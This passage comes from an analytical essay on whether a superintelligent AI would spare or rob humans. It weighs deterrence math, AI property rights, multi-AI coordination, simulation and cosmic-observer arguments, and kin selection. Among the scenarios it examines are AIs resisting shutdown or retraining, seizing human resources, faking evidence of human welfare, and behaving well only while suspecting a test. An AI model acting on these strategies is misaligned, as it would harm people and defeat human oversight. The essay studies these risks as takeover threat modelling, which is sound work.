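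Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But an agent that cares equally about every year can still have reason to seize resources early, because it can use them to acquire more. If its resources grow by 10% a year, a unit today is worth 1.1 units next year, which has the same effect as a δ of 0.91. With yearly periods, no growth in human output and an *S* of 100, the AI does better by seizing everything if its own resources would grow by more than about 29% a year. If *S* is 1,000, growth of just over 2% is enough.

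### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one opportunity to take from humans, so it has no future income to protect and will steal any surplus it finds. People respond by producing only what they need to survive, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay people before they produce it.

Suppose the trade is worth *E* to the AI, ignoring humans and using its time elsewhere is worth *I*, and β is the discount factor for the wait. The AI pays in advance if β ≥ *I*/*E*. If *E* = 50 and *I* = 20, β must be at least 0.4. Thompson adapted this case from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

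If a superintelligence pays in advance, humans don't have to rely on its promises, which may be worthless. The humans' promise to deliver the zinc afterwards is credible because the AI would otherwise use its strength to take what little they have.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, the AI might take its payment back. Thompson's model excludes this possibility because it ends when the trade is complete. A payment in knowledge, such as the formula for a vaccine, would be safer than one in food or machines, because people could keep the knowledge even if the AI wanted it back. Second, refusing to produce a surplus protects people from theft but not from forced labour. Slaves usually owned little worth stealing, but their owners made them work by threatening to hurt them. Thompson discusses slavery only for an AI with a lasting stake in human output, but an AI with a single opportunity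 could also use threats.

Thompson concludes that complete predation occurs only if humans cannot impose sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. But the last three cases also assume that the AI would lose something without human producers. If it would lose nothing, even a very patient AI could have every reason to take what people owned, and they could be unable to resist or escape.

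### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider less extreme AIs that might defeat humans but could also lose. Under current law, these AIs would be their developers' property. A company whose AI shared 40% of its goals would want to replace it with one that shared 80%. The first AI would then achieve none of the goals it didn't share with the company, so it would have reason to resist, and humans would have reason to act first. In the paper's model, "attack" covers anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutting an AI down or retraining it.

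| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AIs with punishment would hardly help, because AIs that already expect humans to shut them down have nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be shut down would not be credible, because humans would gain by revoking it. The two sides also could not rely on a contract not to fight, because the winner could destroy both the other side and the courts.

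Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages it. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts would make cheats pay compensation, which removes the reason to cheat, as the contracts in Tewolde and colleagues' games did. In the model, each side then earns 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

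This calculation gives future payoffs the same weight as present ones. If future payoffs are discounted enough, no number of exchanges can make up for the 5,000. With a discount factor of δ per exchange, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, which is only 3,000 when δ is 0.999. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but this is true only when δ is above 0.9994.

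Frequent trade makes this easier, because δ is closer to 1 when less time passes between exchanges. If both sides discount the future by 5% a year, each needs to earn about 250 a year from trade to match the 5,000, which takes about 84 exchanges a year. As in Thompson's formula, the outcome depends on how the continuing income compares with what the victor could seize.

Even when peace is worth more than war, each side will attack if it thinks the other is likely enough to do so. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice as long as the chance that the other side attacks is below one half. If trade is worth only 5,100, a chance of about 9% is enough to make attacking first better. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, while humans could still make AIs work for nothing. Giving up that free labour would show that humans were serious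 about trading.

These rights would also make punishment more effective, because an AI that owns property can lose it. Courts could fine it or exclude it from markets, which would increase both *F* and *L* in the deterrence condition. Salib and Goldstein would also require AIs not to improve their own abilities without human oversight and not to buy weapons or political influence. They would not give AIs a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves, because these rights could make it hard for humans to tell how powerful AIs had become.

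Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite a randomised experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But this research concerns humans, who cannot replace their trading partners with machines.

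Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not restrain an AI that could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trading with them. If the first AIs that humans considered for rights were already that powerful, "we are dead either way". Rights could also make things worse if an AI used its earnings to become that powerful, because humans might have had a chance of winning an earlier conflict. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, conflict is practically certain anyway. This reply depends on their first table being right. If humans could control moderately powerful AIs in some other way, letting them grow rich would only add to the danger.

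They also suggest making victory less valuable. For example, humans could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI seized power, which might hurt the AI much more than it hurt humans. This lowers *S* in Thompson's formula. If the system destroyed nine tenths of a prize worth 1,000, it would reduce the patience needed for restraint from 0.98 to 0.78. But the AI would have an obvious reason to disable the system first.

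### Would human work stay valuable?

An AI that is better than people at everything can still gain by hiring them because of *comparative advantage*, which depends on what each worker would otherwise be doing. Salib and Goldstein, who draw on the economist Noah Smith, imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Suppose it can use an hour of computing either to find primes that it values at 100 or to guide a robot that repairs its servers. A person needs ten hours for the same repair. The AI is better off hiring the person if ten hours' wages come to less than 100. If it becomes better at finding primes, an hour of its computing is worth more and it can pay higher wages.

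Trade and sanctions could restrain a superintelligence only if human labour uses little of whatever the AI is short of. People need energy to live but not advanced chips, so an AI that is short of chips has reason to hire them. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would instead do the work itself, since it would use less energy than people, and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would remove the shortage, perhaps by developing nuclear fusion. But such an AI would also build more chip factories, which need energy, land and materials, so a shortage of chips could become a shortage of things that people need too.

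Comparative advantage shows that trading with people can be better for the AI than leaving them alone, but not that it is better than seizing what they have. Suppose a person's work is worth 5 a day to the AI after wages, but the land and energy that support the person would be worth 8 a day if the AI used them itself. An AI that had to respect property would hire the person, but one that didn't would gain 3 more a day by taking the land and energy and letting the person die. Something similar happened to farm horses. They could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but on most farms their work was no longer worth their feed and pasture.

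Machines that can replace people also raise *s*, the AI's income after it has seized everything. The table shows how this affects the threshold in Thompson's formula.

| Income per period after seizure (*s*) | Lowest δ for restraint, with *S* = 100 and *T* = 30 |
|---|---|
| 10, because few people are left to work the mines | 0.78 |
| 25, because machines replace most of the lost output | 0.93 |
| 30 or more, because machines replace all of it | none is enough |

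The land and mines would still be there later, so a patient AI could take its regular share for decades and seize the rest once machines could replace human workers. People therefore could not treat a long period of restraint as evidence that it would continue.

Salib and Goldstein think AIs will probably become more efficient than humans at every task of economic value to them, though perhaps later than many expect. They suggest that people could learn new skills that complement what AIs do, and that AIs trained on human writing might prefer that people perform certain tasks. They call the second idea speculative. Such a preference would also protect people in a different way, through the AIs' values rather than people's usefulness.

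Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but might harm them as a side effect, for instance through pollution, and suggests that humans could pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they would pay with, because an AI that needs nothing from them has no reason to accept payment, and it could take anything of theirs that it wanted.

### Does exploitation undermine itself?

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that exploiting others tends to backfire because those others adapt. It mainly criticizes the way developers train AI on fixed data and tests, even though people and other AIs will respond to the AI once it is in use. In one example, three competing AI systems make fake restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people cannot get dinner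 while tables stand empty.

Suppose an AI would gain 5 by exploiting others more aggressively if they behaved as before. If their response reduces its payoff by 8, the AI ends up 3 worse off. If the response reduces its payoff by only 2, the AI ends up 3 better off, and if nobody can respond, it keeps all 5. Trivedi and colleagues' proof that exploitation undermines itself requires that the others choose their best response and that the AI loses more from this response than it gains directly, so the proof doesn't show that people who cannot adapt would be protected.

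Thompson's cases fit this pattern. People adapt by fleeing or producing less, and the AI's restraint depends on how much this hurts it.

Trivedi and colleagues think the effect is stronger for more capable AIs, because harsher exploitation gives others more reason to adapt. But having more reason to adapt does not make people more able to. They also point out that developers can change an AI within days, while laws and skills take months or years to change. If an AI can seize in a week what people would need a year to protect, they won't be able to respond in time.

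Adaptation can also make people weaker. Trivedi and colleagues cite evidence that habitual users of satellite navigation form poorer mental maps, and that pilots who rely on autopilot can lose flying skills. People who depend on an AI in this way would find it harder to stop using it, so they have less to threaten it with. Other adaptations help the exploiter. For example, pricing programs that learn from each other's behaviour can end up keeping prices high, so sellers profit at their customers' expense.

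Trivedi and colleagues also doubt that a superintelligence could predict how everyone would respond to it, partly because people change their behaviour when they learn of a prediction. An AI that was uncertain about people's responses might be cautious while they could still hurt it. It could also reduce its uncertainty by making people unable to respond, which would be worse for them than being exploited.

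### Creatures too weak to resist

David Hume described the limiting case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind ever to resist or to make humans feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought that humans should treat these creatures gently out of humanity but would not owe them justice, and that the creatures could have no property that humans had to respect. The only check on what humans did to them would be "our compassion and kindness".

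Hume reasoned that rules of justice exist because they are useful to those who live under them. Two farmers of similar strength both gain by respecting each other's fields. A farmer who can safely take whatever weaker creatures have gains nothing by promising not to. Being useful would not give the creatures rights either, since humans could order them to work. In Thompson's third case, people are in much the same position as these creatures, because the AI leaves them enough to keep them productive but owes them nothing.

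In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier developed a theory in which morality consists of rules that self-interested agents would accept because each gains. He argued that it can be rational for agents to keep agreements even when they would gain by cheating, because others can partly tell who is disposed to keep agreements and offer them better deals. This goes further than the deterrence condition, since it could restrain an agent that nobody can punish, but it applies only to partners whose cooperation is worth having. Gauthier accepted that animals, and people born with severe disabilities, therefore fall outside this kind of morality.

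Gauthier thought that powerful agents should not base a bargain on coercion. In one of his stories, masters free their slaves on the understanding that they will keep serving voluntarily, which would spare both sides the burdens of violence. Once free, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving. A strong agent that wants willing partners therefore has to offer terms they would accept without the threat of force. A superintelligence that could coerce people with almost no effort or risk would need willing partners much less than the masters did.

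Brian Barry took Hume's conclusion as a reason to reject the idea that justice rests on mutual advantage. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), he argued that justice based on mutual advantage stops applying when one side is far stronger, which is exactly when people usually think justice matters most. He instead defended justice as impartiality, in which terms are fair if everyone could reasonably accept them whatever their bargaining power. On this account, people comply with fair terms because they want to be able to justify their actions to others, including those who could not retaliate.

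Allen Buchanan made a related objection in a 1990 article, *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice*. If rights depend on what someone can contribute, they depend partly on how others have organised society. A man who cannot read might be valuable on a farm but of little use in an office. Those who choose the form of cooperation therefore influence who can contribute, and their choice raises a question of justice. On this view, a superintelligence that redesigned the economy around machines could not excuse its treatment of people by pointing out that they had become useless. Buchanan thought that at least some rights depend on features of the individual other than the power to help or harm.

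Barry and Buchanan give better accounts of what the strong owe the weak, since few people believe that a disabled child has no claim to justice. But neither account gives a selfish agent a reason to comply. Barry's depends on a wish to justify oneself to others, which a superintelligence might not have. The weak would have to rely on the kindness of the strong, as Hume described.

Hume noticed a way weaker people can escape this position. He wrote that in many nations men had reduced women to something like slavery, and that men, when united, had enough physical force to keep them there. But women could usually break up this alliance and share in the rights of society, because some of the men took their side.

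## Would other powerful agents punish it for harming the weak?

If there were several superintelligences, humans might find powerful allies, as the women in Hume's example did. An AI as strong as the offender could seriously hurt it, so *F* in the deterrence condition could stay high however much stronger than people AIs became. That would depend on the other AIs' goals.

*Defect or Cooperate* (2018) works through an example with ten equally strong AIs, one of which cares only about making paperclips. If it attacks the other nine, it ends up with either everything or nothing. If it cooperates, it gets a tenth of everything, unless another AI attacks successfully. The example assumes that another AI's attack would be as likely to succeed as the paperclip maker's.

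| Chance that the others defeat an attacker | Expected share from cooperating | Expected share from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.9% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 50% |

The paperclip AI should cooperate if the other nine AIs would defeat it more than about 91% of the time. But those nine are defending themselves. An AI that robs only humans takes nothing from the other AIs, so they would have to punish it as third parties.

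Suppose humans own 5% of everything and each of ten AIs owns 9.5%. An AI that seized the humans' share alone would have 14.5%, so a 35% chance of losing everything would deter it. But if all ten AIs robbed the humans together, nobody would be left to punish them.

### The fear of being next

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, the economist Robin Hanson asks why short people don't kill all the tall people tonight. He answers that blond people might be next, and nobody knows where it would end. The first attack makes later ones easier to organise, because everyone has seen that enough people will join in. Hanson thinks this is also why people don't rob retirees, and why powerful robots might not rob humans.

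In the example with ten AIs, dividing the humans' property would raise each AI's share from 9.5% to 10%. An AI would still be better off leaving humans alone if the robbery created more than a 5% chance that the AI would later lose everything. When the AIs are equal, this added risk has to exceed the fraction of all property that humans own. If humans owned half, the risk would have to be more than 50%. The AIs' fear of being robbed next therefore protects humans best when humans own a small share of all property.

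*Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a commitment by most of the powerful to side with the victim in any smaller conflict. Such a robbery would be hard to organise because anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority without the rest finding out. Those who hear of the plan have reason to report it, since they risk punishment for keeping quiet. That risk also gives potential second-order free riders a reason to help. The number of powerless people doesn't matter, as long as power is spread among enough agents who uphold the law. If three agents were as powerful as everyone else combined, they could take over much more easily.

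Hanson does not expect robots to share human values. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compares living among them to retiring in a foreign country, where it matters more that neighbours respect property than that they share the retiree's opinions. Humans would be safe if robots used the same law among themselves as they used with humans. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson accepts that a related proposal based on contract law isn't guaranteed to work in every scenario.

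Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives the example of Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody's property would then seem safe, and people would stop working and investing. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on AIs wanting human labour, but Assadi's would apply even if humans did no work and lived off their land and shares.

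In *48*, a podcast interview with Assadi, Filan (2026) objects that AIs could choose to rob only those who no longer produce anything, so productive AIs would have no reason to worry. Assadi replies that an AI that works today will eventually be obsolete too. It will then own savings and produce nothing, like the humans, so it has reason to oppose a rule that allows robbing the unproductive.

This reply assumes that AIs keep improving after humans become obsolete, and that older AIs can't upgrade themselves. Assadi suggests that if AIs can upgrade, humans might be able to too, but Filan expects upgrades to be easier for AIs. The most advanced AIs would have the least to fear. They might hold back only because they still needed weaker AIs, which could stop working in protest.

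Filan also asks why people who expect powerful AIs still eat pigs. If the fear of being next reliably restrained the strong, these people would avoid setting an example of harming the weak. Assadi answers that pigs don't respect a rule against doing so, and that most people have never thought about AI this way, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. But Filan believes that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarian either. Even agents who foresee a stronger successor may not expect it to copy how they treat the weak.

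A single theft could also lead to others. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of robbing humans, and that others follow once one has done it. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 39%. Assadi suggests that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Instead, Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with the Cherokees and removed them. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes became less willing to negotiate and the wars against them grew more costly. But the loss of trust did not prevent the removal, and no power as strong as the United States punished it.

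### Could AIs agree to leave humans out?

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could respect each other's property and still take everything from humans. Two AIs that divided the world between them would have no reason to assign most of it to people who could offer little resistance. They also argue that an AI that robbed humans would not get a reputation as a thief among other AIs, just as someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer steals from other people.

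AIs might also have better ways to judge each other than by past behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to trust, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. Humans couldn't take part in such deals because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. *On owning galaxies* adds that even an AI that respected contracts could probably trick people into signing away their property.

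Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate this well. Neural networks are hard to understand, even for themselves, and one side could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. If AIs still have to predict each other's behaviour from the past, a theft from humans is still evidence of how an AI might treat other AIs. Assadi also notes that Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it does not take his property. But the ice cream seller is a citizen with the same courts and vote as Amazon's employees, and humans might lose that status.

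The two sides differ in their assumptions about who belongs to the group the rules protect. Hanson and Assadi include anyone who owns property under the shared law, so robbing one owner threatens them all. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that members are agents who can hurt each other or make agreements that each can check. On that view, an AI can rob humans without making other AIs feel less safe.

According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, which assumption is more likely to hold depends partly on how sharp the line is between humans and AIs. A sharp line would make it easier for AIs to coordinate to rob humans, because each AI would expect the others to take its side. It would also make the robbery look like a special case, so AIs would be less afraid of being robbed next. Humans would be safer if there were many kinds of AI, as well as mixtures of humans and machines, with no obvious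 place to draw the line.

Hanson therefore recommends that the new minds trade, work and borrow through the same institutions as everyone else. Assadi adds that keeping AIs as slaves would give them a common cause against humans. This is a problem for Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which lets AIs own property but denies them privacy and the right to copy themselves. Those limits may be needed for safety, but separate laws for AIs also draw attention to the line between AIs and humans.

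Both sides agree that these arguments fail if a single AI becomes stronger than everyone else combined. Yudkowsky and Soares find this plausible. Assadi thinks the main way it might happen, through AIs rapidly improving their own software, has only a 5 to 10% chance.

AIs that cared about humans might also help them. In *Defect or Cooperate*, such AIs could threaten to delete the paperclip AI unless it accepted a new rule against harming humans. It might agree, because it could still make paperclips in other ways.

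### An AI that may not be alone in the universe

A single dominant AI would have no equals on Earth, but it might worry about meeting some elsewhere. This gives even an AI with no concern for humans a possible reason to spare them:

1. Other civilisations may exist or arise later, and the AI can't rule this out.
2. Some may be strong enough to hurt the AI, or may have something it wants.
3. They may learn how it treated its makers, and take this as a sign of how it would treat them.
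4. Sparing humans uses few resources, while killing them is irreversible.

Hanson's "grabby aliens" model provides some support for the first premise. In this model, civilisations that expand rapidly through space are rare, and light from the existing ones hasn't reached Earth yet. If humans are early, others may appear over the next several hundred million years.

The fourth premise is that the AI would give up very little by sparing humans. Yudkowsky estimates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy an AI could collect from the Sun. If looking dangerous to another civilisation would lose the AI 1% of its resources, a one in 22 million chance of that loss would be enough to make sparing humans worthwhile.

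Yudkowsky replies that a powerful AI would still need a reason to spare humans, even if doing so took very few of its resources. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and he does not give that to anyone who asks. The possibility that other powerful agents are watching, and would punish the AI for harming humans, is meant to supply the reason. But an AI that acts on very small risks could also have a reason to harm humans, since they might build a rival AI or help an enemy.

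Turchin (2021) answers this question in *Message to Any Future AI*, which he published online for AIs to read. He argues that an AI that spares humans can still kill them later, whereas killing them is irreversible. He also thinks that an AI could make the danger from living humans as small as it liked. This is a good argument for waiting while the AI is uncertain, but not for continuing to spare humans once it is confident that nobody is watching.

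### How the AI makes decisions

The conclusion also depends on the AI's decision theory, meaning the rule by which it chooses between actions.

| Decision theory | What the agent chooses | Why it might spare its makers | When this reason fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | the action with the best effects | others may reward or punish it | nobody will find out |
| Evidential | the action that would be the best news about the world | its restraint suggests that similar AIs are restrained too | ruthlessness seems a better sign that it will survive |
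| Functional | the best policy for all agents that reason as it does | similar AIs will also spare the weak, and it may one day be weak itself | few stronger agents reason as it does |

A causal reasoner is in the same position as the agents in the deterrence condition. The other two kinds of reasoner might show restraint even if no observer learned of it. Suppose an AI would give up 1% of its resources by sparing weaker agents, and has a 5% chance of meeting a stronger agent that could take everything. If the AI uses functional decision theory, the policy is worthwhile when more than a fifth of those stronger agents reason the same way.

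But the AI could choose a narrower policy of sparing only other *AIs*, and not humans. This would protect it just as well if the stronger agents were AIs with the same policy. So the question of who counts as a member comes up again.

Assadi accepts that distant agents can cooperate if they know enough to simulate each other, but doubts that an AI can bargain with agents it knows nothing about, because for any imagined civilisation that rewards an action, one can imagine another that punishes it. Filan replies that some civilisations are more likely than others. At least a small fraction probably arose by something like biological evolution, so they are easier to reason about, and evolution seems unlikely to favour wanting to disrupt other agents' cooperation. *Acausal normalcy* suggests that distant agents could use arguments or proofs about each other instead of simulations, much as two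 FairBots do, though each would still need to know roughly how the other reasons.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers whether powerful agents across the universe might share norms. The "cosmic host" is the agent or group of agents with the most influence at the largest scale. It could consist of advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the creators of a simulation, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists because there are many ways for one to exist. For example, an infinite universe would almost certainly contain other advanced civilisations.

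Members of the host might develop norms by dealing with each other directly, or by predicting how the others would respond to their choices. They might also have come to want similar things as they developed. Even members at war could favour a common rule, just as two warring countries may both wish someone would force them to stop. The host could also influence places it cannot reach. If an AI on Earth cares about what happens elsewhere, the host can base what it does elsewhere on what it predicts the AI will do.

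Bostrom gives prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. The prudential reason is that the host may treat agents according to how they behave. The moral reason is like that of a traveller on a sleeper train who is strong enough to close the window but leaves it open because the other passengers want it open. A selfish superintelligence would respond only to the prudential reason.

Bostrom mainly discusses what kind of AI humans should build, and he warns against caring only about the human species. He does not argue that cosmic norms would protect humans. The host might give each civilisation an equal say, or it might give more weight to the powerful, which would leave humans with almost no say. If most of the host's members were AIs that had escaped their makers' control and shared a goal, they might even prefer that humans fail to control their own AIs.

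*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea relies on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences want, whether aliens expand, and whether very different minds come to think alike. A longer version with the same title presents Bostrom's case as a series of claims that must all be true. If there were six independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 12%. That would still be enough reason for an AI to spare humans if doing so took very little effort or resources. The greater problem is that the host's norms might not favour humans at all.

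### Would observers care, and could they tell?

Even if other civilisations exist, they may not care what happened to humans. A superintelligence might regard humans much as people regard whales, and Australia still trades with Japan despite its long opposition to Japanese whaling. An AI loyal to its own makers would probably care more, because it might see the killing of humans as a betrayal. The argument holds even if the chance of meeting such an AI is small, provided that other civilisations are not more likely to approve of the killing.

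Distance in time may matter more. The paperclip AI in *Defect or Cooperate* values each year's paperclips about a millionth less than the previous year's. This is extremely patient by human standards, yet the AI would give a loss 100 million years away less than 10⁻⁴³ of the weight of the same loss today. Civilisations that far in the future could deter only an AI that discounted the future far less than this one does.

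An AI could also kill humans and fake evidence that they were well, or force a few survivors to look happy. If other agents expected this, they would ignore the evidence, and the AI would gain nothing by treating people well. An AI with nothing to hide could invite visitors and keep detailed records, but a skilled faker might do the same. Faking is less of a concern because sparing humans would take few resources, so an AI would save very little by killing them and faking the evidence.

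Good treatment is also weak evidence about an AI's character, because it takes so few resources. A ruthless AI would give up less than a billionth of its resources if that could gain it trust. But an AI that had killed its makers would look worse, because it had refused to make even this small sacrifice. Observers might therefore distrust AIs that killed their makers without having much trust in those that didn't, and that distrust would still give an AI a reason to spare its makers.

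A more serious objection is that if AIs can read each other's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, they don't need to judge each other by how they treated their makers. An AI that had killed humans could show that it would never attack another AI. However, letting a stranger read its mind could expose its weaknesses, and a more advanced stranger might be able to fake what it showed in return. An AI's record of treating its makers well would be most useful at a first meeting, before either side was willing to let the other read its mind.

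### What if the AI is in a simulation?

The observers might also be outside the AI's world. Turchin describes how Rolf Nelson publicly promised in 2007 that if humans built a friendly AI, it would simulate the hostile AIs they might have built instead and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A hostile AI could then never be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations. If it would gain a millionth of its resources by killing humans, and lose everything it valued by being switched off, a chance of just over one in a million of being in a simulation would deter it.

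This works only if the AI cares about what it would lose in a simulation. An AI that wanted real paperclips would lose little when a simulated world ended, unless the simulators also offered it real resources for good behaviour. Turchin adds that the hostile AI might not believe anyone would keep Nelson's promise. Once a friendly AI was in control, humans would already be safe, so a causal reasoner would gain nothing by running the tests. The threat is more credible if the friendly AI uses functional decision theory, or if its makers build it to keep such promises.

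Simulators might also be looking for ruthless AIs and switch off the gentle ones. If both kinds of test were equally likely, their effects on the AI's choice would cancel out. There is some reason to expect more tests for good behaviour, since developers want to know whether an AI is safe before they release it, and already test AIs with invented scenarios. Turchin's point about irreversibility also favours sparing humans, because an AI that has spared them can still turn ruthless if it later learns that the simulators want ruthlessness. But an AI that behaves well only because it suspects a test has reason to stop once it decides that the world is real.

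### How well would humans live?

Even if every step of this argument holds, humans might get little more than survival. A norm against killing one's makers would allow an AI to keep a few thousand people in a reserve, without freedom or any influence over the future. People who give great weight to suffering might consider a long, miserable captivity worse than extinction.

A small share could still be generous in absolute terms. Turchin asks AIs to spend a millionth of their resources on humans, which for an AI that controlled a galaxy would be the energy of about 100,000 stars. An AI that wanted to look more trustworthy than its rivals might give humans more than the minimum, since larger gifts are harder for a ruthless AI to justify. It would have this incentive only if observers could see how well people lived and cared about it.

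## Does it matter if the strong agent descends from the weak one?

Most children grow stronger than their parents, yet few rob or abandon their parents once they can. If AI systems stood in a similar relation to the humans who built them, descent might restrain an AI that nobody could punish. Grown children may hold back because evolution gives relatives a common interest, because they have inherited or learned a concern for others, or because they will one day be old and weak themselves, but an AI might have none of these reasons.

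### Shared interest between relatives

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed how natural selection can favour helping relatives who never return the help. As *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* explains, a gene for helping spreads when

*rB* > *C*

Here *C* is what the helper loses and *B* is what the recipient gains, both measured in reproductive success. The relatedness *r* measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the helper's genes. It is one half between parent and child and between full siblings. If a woman has one fewer child so that her sister can raise three more, *rB* is 1.5 and *C* is 1, so selection favours the sacrifice. This condition, known as *Hamilton's rule*, does not require the sister to repay or punish anyone, so it can hold however weak she is.

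But relatives' interests overlap only in part. In 1974 Trivers applied Hamilton's reasoning to conflict between parents and offspring. Suppose another month of nursing would increase an infant's fitness by 2 units but reduce its future full siblings' fitness by 3. The mother is equally related to all her children, so selection favours her stopping. The infant is only half as related to its full siblings as to itself, so their loss counts as 1.5 against its gain of 2, and selection favours demanding more milk. Mother and infant are in conflict whenever the siblings' loss is between one and two times the infant's gain. Trivers noted that an infant is too weak to take milk by force, so it has to rely on crying and other psychological tactics.

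Even a close relative can have reason to rob a weaker one, and a grown child may take things from a parent by force instead of begging for them. If a son seizes a field that is worth 2 to him and 3 to his father, he gains 2 and counts his father's loss at half its value, or 1.5, so relatedness does not stop him. It would stop him only if his father lost more than 4.

Under Hamilton's rule, the old also get less protection than the young. Roper, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Inclusive fitness forces of selection in an age-structured population*, explain that biologists have to weight help by the recipient's *reproductive value* as well as by relatedness. Reproductive value is roughly the number of offspring an individual can still expect to have. In an invented example, a woman can share food that raises one relative's chance of surviving the year by 0.2. Sharing it reduces the number of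 children she can expect by 0.1.

| Recipient | Relatedness | Children still expected | *rB* | Does selection favour sharing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her sister, aged 15 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.3 | yes |
| her mother, aged 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | no |
| her mother, aged 70 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | no |

Useful elders are an exception. If a grandmother gathers food for her grandchildren, more of them survive, so her daughter gains by keeping her alive. In Roper and colleagues' model, selection can favour survival past the age of reproduction when old individuals help their kin. Such help may matter more for humans than for other apes. According to *The importance of elders*, chimpanzees feed themselves within a few years of weaning, whereas hunter-gatherers rely heavily on others for up to two decades and then produce a surplus into late life. In *Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the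 life course determine intergenerational transfers*, Hooper, Gurven and colleagues (2015) likewise expected food sharing among the Tsimane of Bolivia to depend on how much people produce at each age as well as on kinship.

An elder that consumes more than it provides is in a worse position. Roper and colleagues cite models in which selection favours an earlier death because it frees resources for relatives. Like trade, kinship therefore protects elders mainly while they are useful, and a superintelligence might have no use for humans.

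An AI isn't related to its makers in Hamilton's sense, because it carries none of their genes. Developers copy the models that please them, much as breeders choose gentle dogs, but this selection stops favouring helpful AIs once the AIs control their own copying. If similarity of design counted as kinship, an AI's closest relatives would be its own copies. Relatedness also halves with every generation, so a person's relatedness to an ancestor ten generations back is only about a thousandth. If AIs built the next AIs, humans might soon be distant ancestors too.

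An AI could still have something that works like relatedness if it valued its makers' welfare. Suppose it counts each unit of harm to them as *v* units of harm to itself. If cheating them would do harm *H*, the deterrence condition becomes

*g* ≤ *L* + *F* + *vH*

Once humans can neither punish the AI nor offer it anything, *L* and *F* are zero, and *v* has to be at least *g*/*H*. If the AI would gain 1 by taking land whose loss would harm people by 1,000, a *v* of 0.001 is enough. If the loss would harm them by only 2, *v* has to be 0.5, the same as the relatedness between a parent and child. A slight concern for humans could therefore prevent a catastrophe that would gain the AI little, but not a long series of smaller losses.

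The AI might also share a goal with humans without valuing them directly. *Inclusive fitness for in-laws* describes how unrelated people can have a common genetic interest in the next generation. A man and his wife's mother, for example, both gain when the couple's children do well. Similarly, humans and an AI might both want to preserve life on Earth. But this shared goal protects humans only as long as the AI thinks they help to preserve it.

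### Motives without incentives

People help their parents out of feelings such as affection and gratitude, without first calculating *rB*. They evolved to have these feelings, along with anger, and act on them even when they gain nothing by doing so. They look after parents with dementia who no longer recognise them, and many will pay to punish strangers, as Fehr and Gächter's students did. An AI that acquired such motives might keep them after it became immune to punishment.

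Caleiro (2021), in *Altruism*, describes how unrewarded kindness can arise. People in sharing experiments often give strangers 40 to 50% of what they have, even in small-scale societies. Caleiro thinks this makes sense because switching to selfish behaviour for the length of an experiment takes mental effort, and people who think nobody is watching may be wrong. Hui and Deacon proposed another possible explanation, that human altruism emerged when natural selection relaxed. If people no longer had to judge exactly when helping would benefit them, a narrow habit of useful cooperation could have broadened into a general willingness to help. Caleiro compares this to the song of the Bengalese finch, which became more complex after domestication.

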